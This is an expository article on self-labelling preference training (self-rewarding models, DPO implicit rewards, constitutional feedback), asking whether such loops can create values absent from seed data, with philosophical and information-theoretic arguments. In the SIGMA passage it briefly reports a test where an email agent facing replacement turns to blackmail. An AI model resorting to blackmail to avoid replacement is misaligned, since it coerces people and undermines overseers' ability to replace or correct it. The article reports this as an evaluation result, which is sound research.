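# Can a Model's Self-Generated Preference Labels Encode Values Its Seed Data Never Contained?

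## How a model labels its own preferences

A self-generated preference label is a language model's judgment of which of two answers to a question is better, used to train that same model. A language model begins as a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing but does not reliably give users what they want. Developers usually address this by asking people to compare pairs of answers, then training the model to write more answers like the ones people chose. Collecting these comparisons is slow and expensive, so since about 2022 researchers have had language models make a growing share of them.

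The process starts with seed data, which consists of examples or preference labels made by people. The model then writes answers to new questions, compares them, trains on its own judgments, and repeats these steps. Each repetition is called a round. The same model is called the policy when it writes answers and the judge when it compares or scores them.

After a round or two, the model's own labels can outnumber the human examples, and it becomes unclear where the values in those labels come from. Perhaps the labels can only repeat, spread or strengthen what the seed data implied. They might also express values that the base model absorbed from its pretraining text, or repeated selection and retraining might push the model towards preferences found in neither the seed data nor the pretraining text. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing fairly exactly what a label is and what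 goes into making one.

### From a preference to a change in the model

A preference pair consists of a question x and two answers, with a mark on the better one. The mark records which answer won, but neither the margin nor the reason. To learn from many such marks, most methods assume that every answer has a hidden numerical reward r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their rewards. The standard form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

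P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so preference labels can determine the order of the rewards and the distances between them, but not an absolute level of quality.

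The older way to use the labels, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes two steps. Developers fit a separate reward model to the human choices, and then train the policy to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, begins from the same goal:

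maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference policy (a copy of the model from before this stage of training), KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, and β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice, but one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

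r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so Z(x) cancels. The difference then depends on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to each answer, which can be computed directly. DPO adjusts the policy to make these differences fit the labels. Each update raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

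The expression β · log(π/π₀) is the implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1, a common choice, and training has made answer A a thousand times more probable than before while leaving B unchanged. The implicit reward gap is then about 0.69, and the model's implied preference for A is two to one. Over a 300-word answer, a thousandfold increase comes to only about 2% per word. A model trained with DPO therefore ranks all possible answers to every possible question, including questions nobody labelled.

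### One round of Self-Rewarding Language Models

The other way to get a model's verdict is to prompt it with the question, the answer and marking instructions, then read the score from its reply. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024) combined this kind of judge with DPO, using the same model as both the judge and the model being trained. Much later work followed this procedure.

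Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, and two sets of seed data drawn from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The first set was 3,200 human-written questions with highly ranked answers. The second was 1,630 examples of judging answers. People had ranked the Open Assistant answers, but the collection had no written justifications or scores, so the researchers had a model trained only on the first set write them, and kept the outputs whose order agreed with the human ranking. Even the seed data therefore includes the model's own justifications and scores alongside human rankings.

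After ordinary fine-tuning on both sets, a round ran as follows:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new questions in the style of the seed.
2. The policy wrote four candidate answers to each question.
3. The same model, now as judge, gave each answer a score from 0 to 5. It did this three times, and the average counted.
4. The best and the worst of the four answers became a preference pair. If they tied, the question dropped out.
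5. DPO trained the model on these pairs, and the result served as both policy and judge in the next round.

The first self-labelled set had 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. In a version without the judging examples, the judge gave almost everything a 4, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first round, and the model improved much more slowly.

Yuan and colleagues measured progress on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of comparisons after the seed training alone, 15.38% after one round of self-labelling and 20.44% after two. (They count the seed training as the first of three iterations.) A small blind comparison by the researchers also showed improvement. The model's judgments also came to agree more often with held-out human rankings, rising from 78.7% of pairs to 81.7%, although it was given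 no new examples of judging.

The gains were uneven. On AlpacaEval, the win rate did not improve for mathematics and logical reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. Because they used a 2023 base model and a seed with few reasoning questions, this result is weak evidence about the limits of self-training in general, but it is consistent with a loop that draws out existing abilities more than it adds new ones. The change in answer length fits that interpretation less well. Average length rose from roughly 1,092 to 2,552 characters over the same period, although the judge's instructions do not reward length and the top score requires an answer without extraneous material. Length is more a matter of style than of values,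 but the increase shows that a loop can steadily change a model's behavior in a way nobody asked for.

### Labels without a judge prompt

The implicit reward can label pairs without prompting the model for a judgment. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that already followed instructions and trained it with DPO on 2,000 preference pairs, 3.3% of the public UltraFeedback dataset. They treat these labels as human preferences, though the labels came from GPT-4. The model then wrote two answers to each of thousands of new questions, and the answer with the higher implicit reward, meaning the one that the earlier preference training had made relatively more likely, was labeled the winner. They ran three rounds of this, using softer labels for the pairs on which the model was least certain.

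The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7.68% after the seed training to 21.13%. Corrected for answer length, it rose from 9.03% to 15.39%, so a fair part of the gain came from longer answers. Using a prompted judge in the same set-up gave only 9.18%, probably because a model of that size is a poor judge.

The 2,000 seed pairs cannot settle how to rank answers to 58,000 other questions, so the new labels also depend on what the model had learned before. This is true even though the labels look like a pure extension of the seed data, since the method uses no written criteria. Kim and colleagues also ran their method with no seed labels, using an instruction-tuned Mistral model as the policy and its base model as the reference. The win rate still rose from 6.31% to 9.79%. The labels in that run can only have reflected what the instruction tuning had changed.

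*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the prompted judge and the implicit reward of a single model, another 7-billion-parameter Mistral, during self-rewarding training. The two picked different winners in about half of all pairs in every round, as often as they would by chance. At least in a small model, then, there is no single "model's own preference", and the values in a set of self-made labels depend on which of the two methods produced them. Zhou and colleagues trained the two to agree and used only the pairs on which they did, which gave better results than either method alone.

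### Feedback under a constitution

The judge in a self-rewarding loop works from a short marking scheme. Developers can spell out the values they care about at greater length in a constitution, a set of principles used in the judge's prompt. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, introduced this method. Their judge saw a conversation, two possible replies labelled (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Under one principle, the judge was to choose the reply that was less harmful and more like what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The label was the probability that the judge assigned to each letter, which preserved near ties and worked much better than forcing every verdict to 0 or 1.

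This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. No person supplied a preference label about harm. If "the seed" means only the human preference labels, then training introduced a value that the seed did not contain. But that value still came from people, who wrote it down in sentences instead of labeling comparisons. A base model can apply such sentences because of what it learned in pretraining.

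Companies now use this approach in training commercial models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long document that gives reasons, unlike the earlier list of rules. Claude uses the constitution to generate training data for its successors, including rankings of possible responses.

In *SIGMA* (October 2026), Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues took the idea further. They gave one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, a document of principles adapted in part from Claude's constitution, along with a short list of subject areas and ways an AI system might go wrong. From these the model wrote its own dilemmas, wrote a marking scheme (a rubric) for each, and scored its own answers, with no stronger model involved. In a test where an email agent facing replacement can turn to blackmail or worse, the rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On another test, the score for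 carrying out harmful requests rose slightly, from 22.6 to 26.7, when reinforcement learning used only the model's verdicts on whether an answer followed the principles, but fell to 14.9 when it also used the rubrics. The outcome therefore seems to have depended on how the model spelled out the principles for particular cases, as well as on the principles themselves.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

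Self-labelling is now used beyond small experiments. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a large model that gives itself feedback on open-ended questions by taking a vote among several of its own judgments. *DeDPO* (2026) applies labelling by implicit reward to image-generating models.

Much of the other recent work tries to keep the loop from failing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that as a model improves, its worst answer becomes more like its best. In their runs, the quality gap between the two shrank ninefold over four rounds, and DPO provides almost no training signal when two answers are nearly identical. They therefore take losing answers from the original model where those score lower, and look for better winning answers from a version trained one step ahead. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation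 for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) instead adds one answer from a stronger model to each question as a fixed reference point, on the grounds that purely self-driven signals tend to drift.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) helps explain why errors build up by separating the effect of bad labels from the effect of the loop. The researchers corrupted the labels of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model until its verdicts agreed with those of GPT-5 only 72.1% of the time, then ran two versions from the same first update. By the third round, answer quality had fallen a further 0.1 points when the judge kept its original weights and 12.8 points when the judge changed along with the policy. With uncorrupted labels, at 84.8% agreement, the same loop improved the model. A self-labelling loop can therefore magnify what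 is in its early labels, including mistakes.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical study of a much simpler loop with no judge prompt, in which the model's reward for an answer is the log-probability it already gives that answer. The paper proves that the effect of a hesitant starting model fades exponentially over rounds. However, putting this reward into the DPO solution above shows that the starting model's ranking of answers remains. Each ideal round raises every answer's probability to a power greater than one and rescales, which makes likely answers likelier without changing their order. In this simplified case, at least, self-labelling only amplifies the preferences the model started with.

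### What goes in besides the seed

Practical loops have more inputs than that one, and some are easy to overlook when asking whether a value was "in the seed".

| Input | Yuan and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | *Constitutional AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B, already instruction-tuned | Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters |
| Seed data | 3,200 instruction examples, 1,630 judging examples | 2,000 preference pairs | 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness |
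| Written criteria | Five-point marking scheme | None | 16 principles |
| New questions | Written by Llama 2-Chat 70B | 58,000 from UltraFeedback, without labels | 42,496 by people, 140,335 by a model |
| Chance | Sampling of answers and scores | Sampling of answers | Sampling of answers, random choice of principle |

Together these make up the starting state of the loop, apart from the random numbers, which are generated as it runs. The questions have no labels attached, but they determine which conflicts between values the model has to settle. If they are all requests for recipes, the loop produces no labels about when to keep a secret. Random sampling makes comparison possible, because four answers generated without randomness would be identical. As a result, two runs from the same starting state compare different answers and may train on different winners.

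A closed loop receives nothing after its starting state except random numbers. Fu and colleagues' idealised model is a closed loop. Yuan and colleagues' procedure is nearly one, because they prepared the questions in advance. But they also had another company's model, Claude 2, compare successive versions during training to decide when to stop, so Claude 2's preferences partly influenced which version they kept.

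The judge's prompt is the input that most obviously bears on values. Yuan and colleagues tried two marking schemes on the same model. The model's verdicts matched the human order in 65.1% of pairs with one scheme and 26.6% with the other, whose scores correlated slightly negatively with the human ranking. The wording alone caused this difference, before any self-training.

The wording of the judge's prompt expresses values. The scheme they adopted gives one point each for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the question, for being useful, for a clear and well-organised answer in the voice of an AI assistant, and for expert knowledge delivered in an engaging way. No point depends on whether the answer could hurt someone or is fair to both sides of a dispute. The judge prompt in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) expresses different values, calling for answers that are helpful, relevant, concise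 and, where appropriate, creative. It also tells the judge to write its own answer first and compare the others with it, which may favour text that resembles the judge's own. Human values still shape the criteria when the model writes them. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the model drafts its own rubric for each question, but its instructions forbid it to reward wordiness or polish unless the question calls for them. If a self-rewarding model comes to favour confident, expert-sounding prose in an assistant's voice, the cause may therefore be the judge's prompt, which explicitly rewards that style, rather than the seed examples or anything the loop invented.

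## What it means for a value to be absent from the seed data

"Value" and "seed data" both need definitions, because the answer to the main question can depend on either one. It is debatable whether a taste for confident, expert-sounding prose counts as a value, and whether the judge's prompt counts as seed data.

### Value content

Value content is a stable tendency to rank answers along some dimension, shown across many different prompts. For example, a judge has value content about caution if it prefers the more cautious of two answers on medicines, mortgages and rock climbing. Preferring the cautious answer to a single question about aspirin isn't enough to show that tendency.

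Existing measurements use similar definitions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) defines a model's value on a topic such as immigration as its probability of supporting it, opposing it or staying neutral, averaged over 50 questions per topic and five answers to each question. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia et al., 2026) follows the psychologist Milton Rokeach in treating values as standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. It therefore tests models on scenarios in which two values support different actions. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) counts as a value any normative consideration that a response states or displays, and found 3,307 of them in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. Some, such as transparency, appeared across contexts, but many were specific to particular ones.

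That finding is awkward for a definition that requires stability. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) goes further and argues that a model's values form a probability distribution rather than a point, because the model has absorbed the writing of a whole population. The values it expresses vary with the context and its line of reasoning, around a core fixed in its weights. The definition still works if "stable" describes the average over a range of prompts rather than each verdict, but then a claim about a model's values must specify that range.

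Limited capability, style and random error can all look like a value in a set of labels. A judge that rejects correct proofs because it can't follow them has no preference for wrong ones. If it can identify the correct proof when asked but still ranks the other higher, it does have a preference. Style is harder to separate because values often show in it. For example, respect for authority may appear as a habit of citing officials or as advice to obey them. Rewriting both answers in the same tone and at the same length helps, since a preference that survives this concerns more than form. Random error averages out, though this can take many prompts. A judge with no preference would favour the more deferential answer in at least 55 of 100 pairs about 18% of the time, but in at least 550 of 1,000 pairs less than 0.1% of the time.

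### Four relations between a value and the seed

Several reward functions can fit the seed's preference labels about equally well. If all the best-fitting ones include a value, the seed implies it. If they all include its opposite, the value is contrary to the seed. If they disagree, the seed leaves the value open. A value can also be stated outright in the seed, for example in a written justification for a label. The table shows how this works for the value of admitting uncertainty.

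| Relation | What the seed might contain |
|---|---|
| Stated | A justification that praises an answer for admitting what it doesn't know |
| Implied | 500 pairs on varied topics in which the answer that admits uncertainty always wins, without comment |
| Left open | 500 pairs in which both answers are equally frank about uncertainty |
| Contrary | 500 pairs in which the answer that admits uncertainty always loses |

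How much a seed dataset determines about values depends on how much it covers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes the most favourable case, in which the exact choice probabilities for every pair of options are known and determine each option's total reward up to a constant. Real data fall far short of this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data of a given kind, so a seed of a few thousand pairs must leave a great deal undetermined.

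The line between "implied" and "left open" is also less firm than it looks in the table. A reward function that favoured frank answers on the 500 labelled questions and evasive ones everywhere else would fit the labels perfectly. Most people would reject that function as perverse because of an assumption about how to generalise, not because the labels rule it out, and a model may generalise differently.

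Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that a list of the values in a seed is a poor guide to which other values the seed will move. They used DPO to train four base models on one value at a time, with 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values, and measured how each run shifted the model on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activations when applying the two values was a much better predictor (0.45). However, they compared the descriptions using a standard text-similarity model, which is a crude substitute for a careful reader.

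Public datasets can leave a value open or imply one that nobody intended. Bhatia and colleagues examined UltraFeedback, the source of the 2,000 seed pairs in *Spread Preference Annotation*, and found that the winning and losing answers differ mostly in wording, tone and length, and hardly at all in the positions they take. Training on it barely changed the models' stances, so seeds from this source probably leave most political and moral questions open. The same researchers also studied WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. Both are used mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but on immigration, 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38,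 while fine-tuning it on Alpaca made it more supportive.

### Two baselines

A value can be absent from the seed data and still present elsewhere in the starting state. In *Constitutional AI*, for example, harmlessness came from the written principles, which were part of the starting state, and not from the human labels in the seed data.

Much of the disagreement about self-generated labels comes from comparing them with different baselines. People who think a closed loop adds nothing compare its output with the whole starting state, including the pretrained model. Everything the loop does follows from that state and some random numbers, so they conclude that its labels can only rework what was already there. People who think the labels express values from pretraining compare them with the seed data alone. A small seed leaves most values undetermined, so something else must determine them.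 *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026), for instance, locates the supervision behind self-improvement in the pretrained model. The two positions are compatible because a value from pretraining can be missing from the seed data but already present in the starting state.

The view that the loop itself produces values makes a stronger claim, that selection and chance can give a model values that neither its seed data nor its pretraining supplied. Whether this contradicts the closed-loop view depends on what it means for this starting state to contain a value. The starting state may already express the value in its verdicts, represent it without acting on it, or merely lead to it once the loop runs. If merely leading to a value counts as containing it, then by definition a loop without randomness can't produce a new one. But if only expressed values count, even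 eliciting a value that the base model clearly represented would count as producing a new one. Neither definition is very informative, so it is more useful to ask what the starting state contributed and how the loop changed it.

### An example: accuracy and deference

Suppose a model's reward for an answer is

r = a × accuracy + b × deference to authority

The seed consists of 1,000 pairs in which the two answers differ in accuracy but are equally deferential. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that answer A wins depends only on the reward gap:

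r(A) − r(B) = a × (difference in accuracy) + b × 0

So b drops out. The labels are exactly as likely if b is 5 as if it is −5, and training on them estimates a but leaves b wherever the base model had it. Say that this is 0.2. The seed leaves deference open, and the starting state contains a slight lean towards it. (A real network has no separate dial for each value. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that training on accuracy could move b too, in a direction that is hard to foresee.)

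Now the model labels new pairs whose answers are equally accurate but differ by one unit in deference. It prefers the more deferential answer with probability σ(0.2), or 55%. The outcome depends on how the labels record this preference.

Soft labels keep the 55%. Refitting then looks for the b that minimises

−0.55 · log σ(b) − 0.45 · log σ(−b)

The minimum lies where σ(b) = 0.55, which is b = 0.2 again. However many rounds the loop runs, deference stays where it was.

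Hard labels record only a winner. If the winner is always the likelier answer, the deferential answer wins every pair, so a 55% preference becomes a 100% win rate in the labels. The quantity to minimise is now −log σ(b), which keeps falling as b rises. No finite b makes the probability 100%, so b rises until something stops it. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO has the same problem. When one answer is certain to win, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and DPO's β can slow the gap's growth but can't keep it finite. That takes some other form of regularization, such as stopping early or adding a penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 × (b − b₀)² on the average loss, where b₀ is the value of b at the start of the round, b rises from 0.2 to about 1.7 in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 3.0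 in the third. The model then prefers the deferential answer 85%, 92% and 95% of the time, respectively.

Real loops have used both kinds of label. The judge in *Constitutional AI* gave probabilities, whereas Yuan and colleagues turned the best and worst answers into hard-labelled pairs. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) attribute some of the errors that build up in self-rewarding models to hard labels on answers of similar quality. They soften the labels where the current model and its predecessor rank the answers differently. This should help with verdicts that flip from round to round, but it would do little about a slight preference that every version of the model shares, like the one in this example.

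The strong preference for deference is new relative to the seed data, but it amplifies a weaker preference the model had before the loop began. The added strength matters when values conflict. Suppose the weight on accuracy, a, is 1, and one of two answers is a full unit more deferential but half a unit less accurate. Before the loop, the deferential answer's reward is lower by 0.3, and the model prefers the more accurate answer 57% of the time. After one round of hard labels, the deferential answer's reward is higher by 1.2, and the model prefers it 77% of the time. Amplifying an existing tendency has therefore reversed the model's usual choice. The order would have stayed the same if a had grown in the same proportion as b, the weight on deference. It changed because the new pairs differed only in deference, so the supply of questions was partly responsible. If b had started at exactly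 zero, the direction of the preference would have depended on chance.

### Are the consequences of accepted values new?

Some loops do more than strengthen a tendency. To write a rubric for each dilemma, the model in *SIGMA* had to work out what its principles required in cases that nobody had listed. Philosophers have long argued over whether such reasoning yields anything new, and the answer depends on the kind of reasoning.

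Logical deduction has the weakest claim to adding a value absent from the seed data. Suppose a seed states that answers must never mislead, and that a true statistic chosen to give a false impression misleads. It follows that answers must not use such statistics. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that such a conclusion never goes beyond its premises, and is at most "psychologically new" to someone who had overlooked it. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) explains that if the information in a statement consists of the possible situations it rules out, a valid conclusion rules out nothing that its premises don't already rule out.

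D'Agostino and Floridi also present objections to the view that deduction adds no information. Michael Dummett objected that anyone who accepted the axioms of a mathematical theory would then know all its theorems, which is absurd. Jaakko Hintikka thought a measure of information had little use if people could not always work out, even in principle, how much they had. D'Agostino and Floridi argue that some deductions are informative because they require temporary assumptions that the premises don't contain. Both views are partly right about values. Someone who accepts the rule about misleading people but rejects its consequence is inconsistent, so the consequence adds no new commitment. Drawing the consequence can still change behaviour, since a model that hasn't drawn it may go on using the statistics.

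Moral principles are rarely precise enough to settle a case by deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* gives the example of W. D. Ross, who thought that a duty to keep a promise can give way to a duty to prevent a serious accident, but saw no general rule for weighing such duties. One response is to make the principle more exact for the case at hand. "Be honest but kind" might become "tell dying patients their prognosis unless they ask not to hear it", or "tell them only if they ask". The ethicist Timothy Furlan notes that this approach has spread widely in bioethics, because abstract principles are indeterminate and both deduction and balancing have limits.

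When two versions of a principle both fit the original, whoever chooses between them adds something the original left open. This is a stronger argument for novelty than any based on deduction. The reply is that the choice draws on judgment the reasoner already has. Ross relied on the practical judgment of people with a good upbringing, and a model's counterpart to that upbringing is its pretraining and seed training. On that account, a specification can be new relative to the seed data but not to the model's starting state. Philosophers disagree more deeply about whether reasoning can create motives at all. In Hume's account, existing passions limit what moral reasoning can achieve. John Rawls pointed to desires that can only be described by referring to a principle, such as wanting to bear one's fair share of society's burdens, and doubted that anyone could set limits on what people might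 come to want through thought.

Rawls also proposed the method of reflective equilibrium, in which even the starting values can change. A person begins with considered judgments about cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises both until they fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun formalised this in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* as a model with a set of commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. In the narrow form of the method, the person only tidies up their initial judgments, while in the wide form they also consider rival principles, arguments and background theories, and may extend a principle to subjects on which they had no view before.

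The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes Michael DePaul's radical version, in which the outcome can be discontinuous with the initial beliefs, as when someone converts to the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche. Such a conversion seems to be more than a repetition of the person's earlier beliefs. But principles and theories have an effect only if the person finds them convincing, so the result still depends on capacities the person had at the start. The arguments behind a conversion also tend to come from outside, for example from reading Marx, whereas in a closed loop they can come only from what the base model has already learned.

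A better reason for calling the result new is that the starting judgments may not determine it. Rawls accepted that one person might reach different equilibria depending on the course of the reflection. If the same is true of a model, the order of the questions and the random choice of answers could determine which of several equilibria it reaches from the same starting judgments. Critics of reflective equilibrium regard this as a defect, since an outcome that depends on the path looks arbitrary. Their objection is a reason to distrust the resulting values, but not to deny that they are new.

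### Tests for novelty

To find out where a value came from, researchers can change one part of the starting state at a time and see whether the value changes.

Researchers can change the seed while holding everything else fixed. Bhatia and colleagues did this with 9,453 questions, each paired with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. They always labeled the supportive answer as preferred in one version of the data, and reversed the labels in the other. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model already leaned towards supporting immigration. When the labels favored support, DPO raised the model's probability of a supportive stance by 0.53. When they favored opposition, the model shifted only partly towards it, and opposition did not become its main stance. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, changed little in either direction. A value that persists under reversed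 labels can't have come from the seed, although how well it persists clearly depends on the training method.

Changing the base model while keeping the seed data fixed tests whether a value comes from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, on identical preference data with identical settings. They had the models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about love and relationships higher. The gap narrowed early in training and then held steady. Overcoming it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even that many did not close the gap between either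 family and a third, Qwen. Self-labelling loops often start from only a few thousand human examples, so the base model probably influences them more.

The remaining test is to repeat the procedure with different random seeds. (A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator and is unrelated to seed data.) *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) combined all three tests in a study of 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by the way a question is framed. The study trained two base models on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for every combination. The patterns of bias grouped more tightly by base model than by dataset (0.104 against 0.028 on a standard measure of clustering). Individual biases varied moderately between random seeds, and some nearly vanished in one run but were strong in another,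 so a single run could mislead us about where a bias comes from. Cognitive biases are not values, but the same design would work for values. Because it pairs every base model with every dataset, it can also reveal a tendency that appears only in one particular pairing.

These experiments trained models on fixed datasets, not on their own labels. To apply the tests to a self-labelling loop, researchers also need to measure the model after seed training but before the first round, so that they can separate the loop's effects from those of seed training. They need to vary the judge's prompt and the supply of questions, just as they vary the seed and the base model. If a value differs between runs from the same starting state, it is partly due to chance. The best evidence that the loop itself produced a value would be a tendency that was missing before the first round, appeared in nearly every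 run, and persisted when researchers replaced each part of the starting state in turn.

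## The argument that a closed loop cannot add information

Swapping seeds and base models can show where a value came from in one loop. The strongest argument that self-labelling only rearranges its inputs would settle the question for every closed loop. It applies the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, to the labels a model makes for itself.

### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

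The entropy of an unknown quantity X, written H(X), measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about it. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between X and some evidence Y is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent.

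Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the people of some country want doctors to give bad news bluntly or gently. A survey that finds the right answer 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information about their preference. If a clerk miscopies the result one time in ten, the copy matches the truth 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. A more careful clerk could lose less, but no amount of rewording or reflection on the survey would take the copy above 0.53 bits unless the clerk learned something about the people from another source.

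The data processing inequality generalises this. Suppose Z depends on X only through Y, which one writes as the chain X → Y → Z. Then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. One can split the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

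The term I(X; Z | Y) is the information about X that Z adds once Y is known. It is zero in the chain, so I(X; Z) = I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | Z). The subtracted term can't be negative, so I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

### From human values to the labels

Let V stand for the values people hold. The calculation needs V to be uncertain, because nothing can carry information about a known constant. One therefore imagines many possible populations with different values, each of which would have written different books and chosen different answers. Let M₀ be the model after seed training, L₁ the answers and labels it produces in the first round, and M₁ the model after training on them. The chain is then:

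V → (pretraining corpus, seed data) → M₀ → (M₀, L₁) → M₁ → (M₁, L₂) → M₂ → …

M₀ appears again beside L₁ because training continues from the existing weights and doesn't start afresh. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, derive a bound for chains of this kind, with a capability the model is trying to acquire in the place of V. For values, the derivation runs as follows:

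1. M₀ produces L₁ from its own weights and random numbers that have nothing to do with V. Someone who knew M₀ would learn nothing more about V from L₁, so I(V; M₀, L₁) = I(V; M₀).
2. Training computes M₁ from M₀, L₁ and more random numbers. By the data processing inequality, I(V; M₁) ≤ I(V; M₀, L₁) = I(V; M₀).
3. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so I(V; Mₜ) ≤ I(V; M₀) for every t. The labels obey the same limit, since each model computes them from its own weights.

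People also wrote the judge's prompt and many of the questions, and these carry information about V too. The complete upper bound is therefore the information about V in the whole starting state, which includes M₀, the prompt, and those questions.

The full argument against new values needs one more premise, which is about values and not about information:

1. After its start, a closed loop computes everything from its starting state and random numbers.
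2. The random numbers are independent of what people value.
3. It follows that neither the labels nor any later model can carry more information about human values than the starting state did.
4. Gaining a value means gaining information about what people value.
5. A closed loop therefore can't gain a value.

The argument holds for models of any size, for any number of rounds, and for every way of turning labels into updates. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to either show that real loops are open or deny that gaining a value means gaining information about people.

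Proofs that self-labelling works don't refute this argument. Fu and colleagues proved that the effect of the starting model's low confidence fades over the rounds, but they define the best answer to a question as the one the model gives the highest probability. In their analysis of a single round, the model fails on a question if it gives that answer a probability of one half or less. By this standard, a model can succeed by becoming more confident, without learning anything about what people want.

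Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that perfect copying also leaves a model unchanged. A model trained to imitate text drawn from a distribution Q does best by reproducing Q exactly, so with unlimited data and perfect training, a successor trained on its predecessor's text would be identical to it. In the example of accuracy and deference, soft labels likewise preserved the model's slight lean towards deference.

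### Are real loops closed?

The bound changes as soon as anything else enters. If S is a signal that arrives from outside during a round, then, as Li and colleagues show, the limit becomes:

I(V; Mₜ₊₁) ≤ I(V; Mₜ) + I(V; S | Mₜ)

The last term is the information S adds about V beyond what the model already contains. Li and colleagues count a fixed rubric or constitution as an outside signal because it doesn't change as the model does. Treating it as part of the starting state gives the same result. A constitution raises the ceiling once, by the amount of information it contains about people's values that M₀ lacked. Reusing the same principles in later rounds doesn't raise it further.

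New questions are the easiest source of outside information to overlook. Even without labels, what people ask about and how they phrase it are evidence of what they care about. *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) describes a reward model that labels a fresh batch of unlabelled data in each round, discards the labels that look unreliable, and retrains on the rest. The model produces every label, but the loop is still open if the fresh data contain anything new about people. Questions alone can matter in practice. Wang and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whose self-training on mathematics had stalled and gave it questions from public collections, choosing those that resembled its failures. The model still wrote and checked its own solutions, and its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 53.6% to 55.7%.

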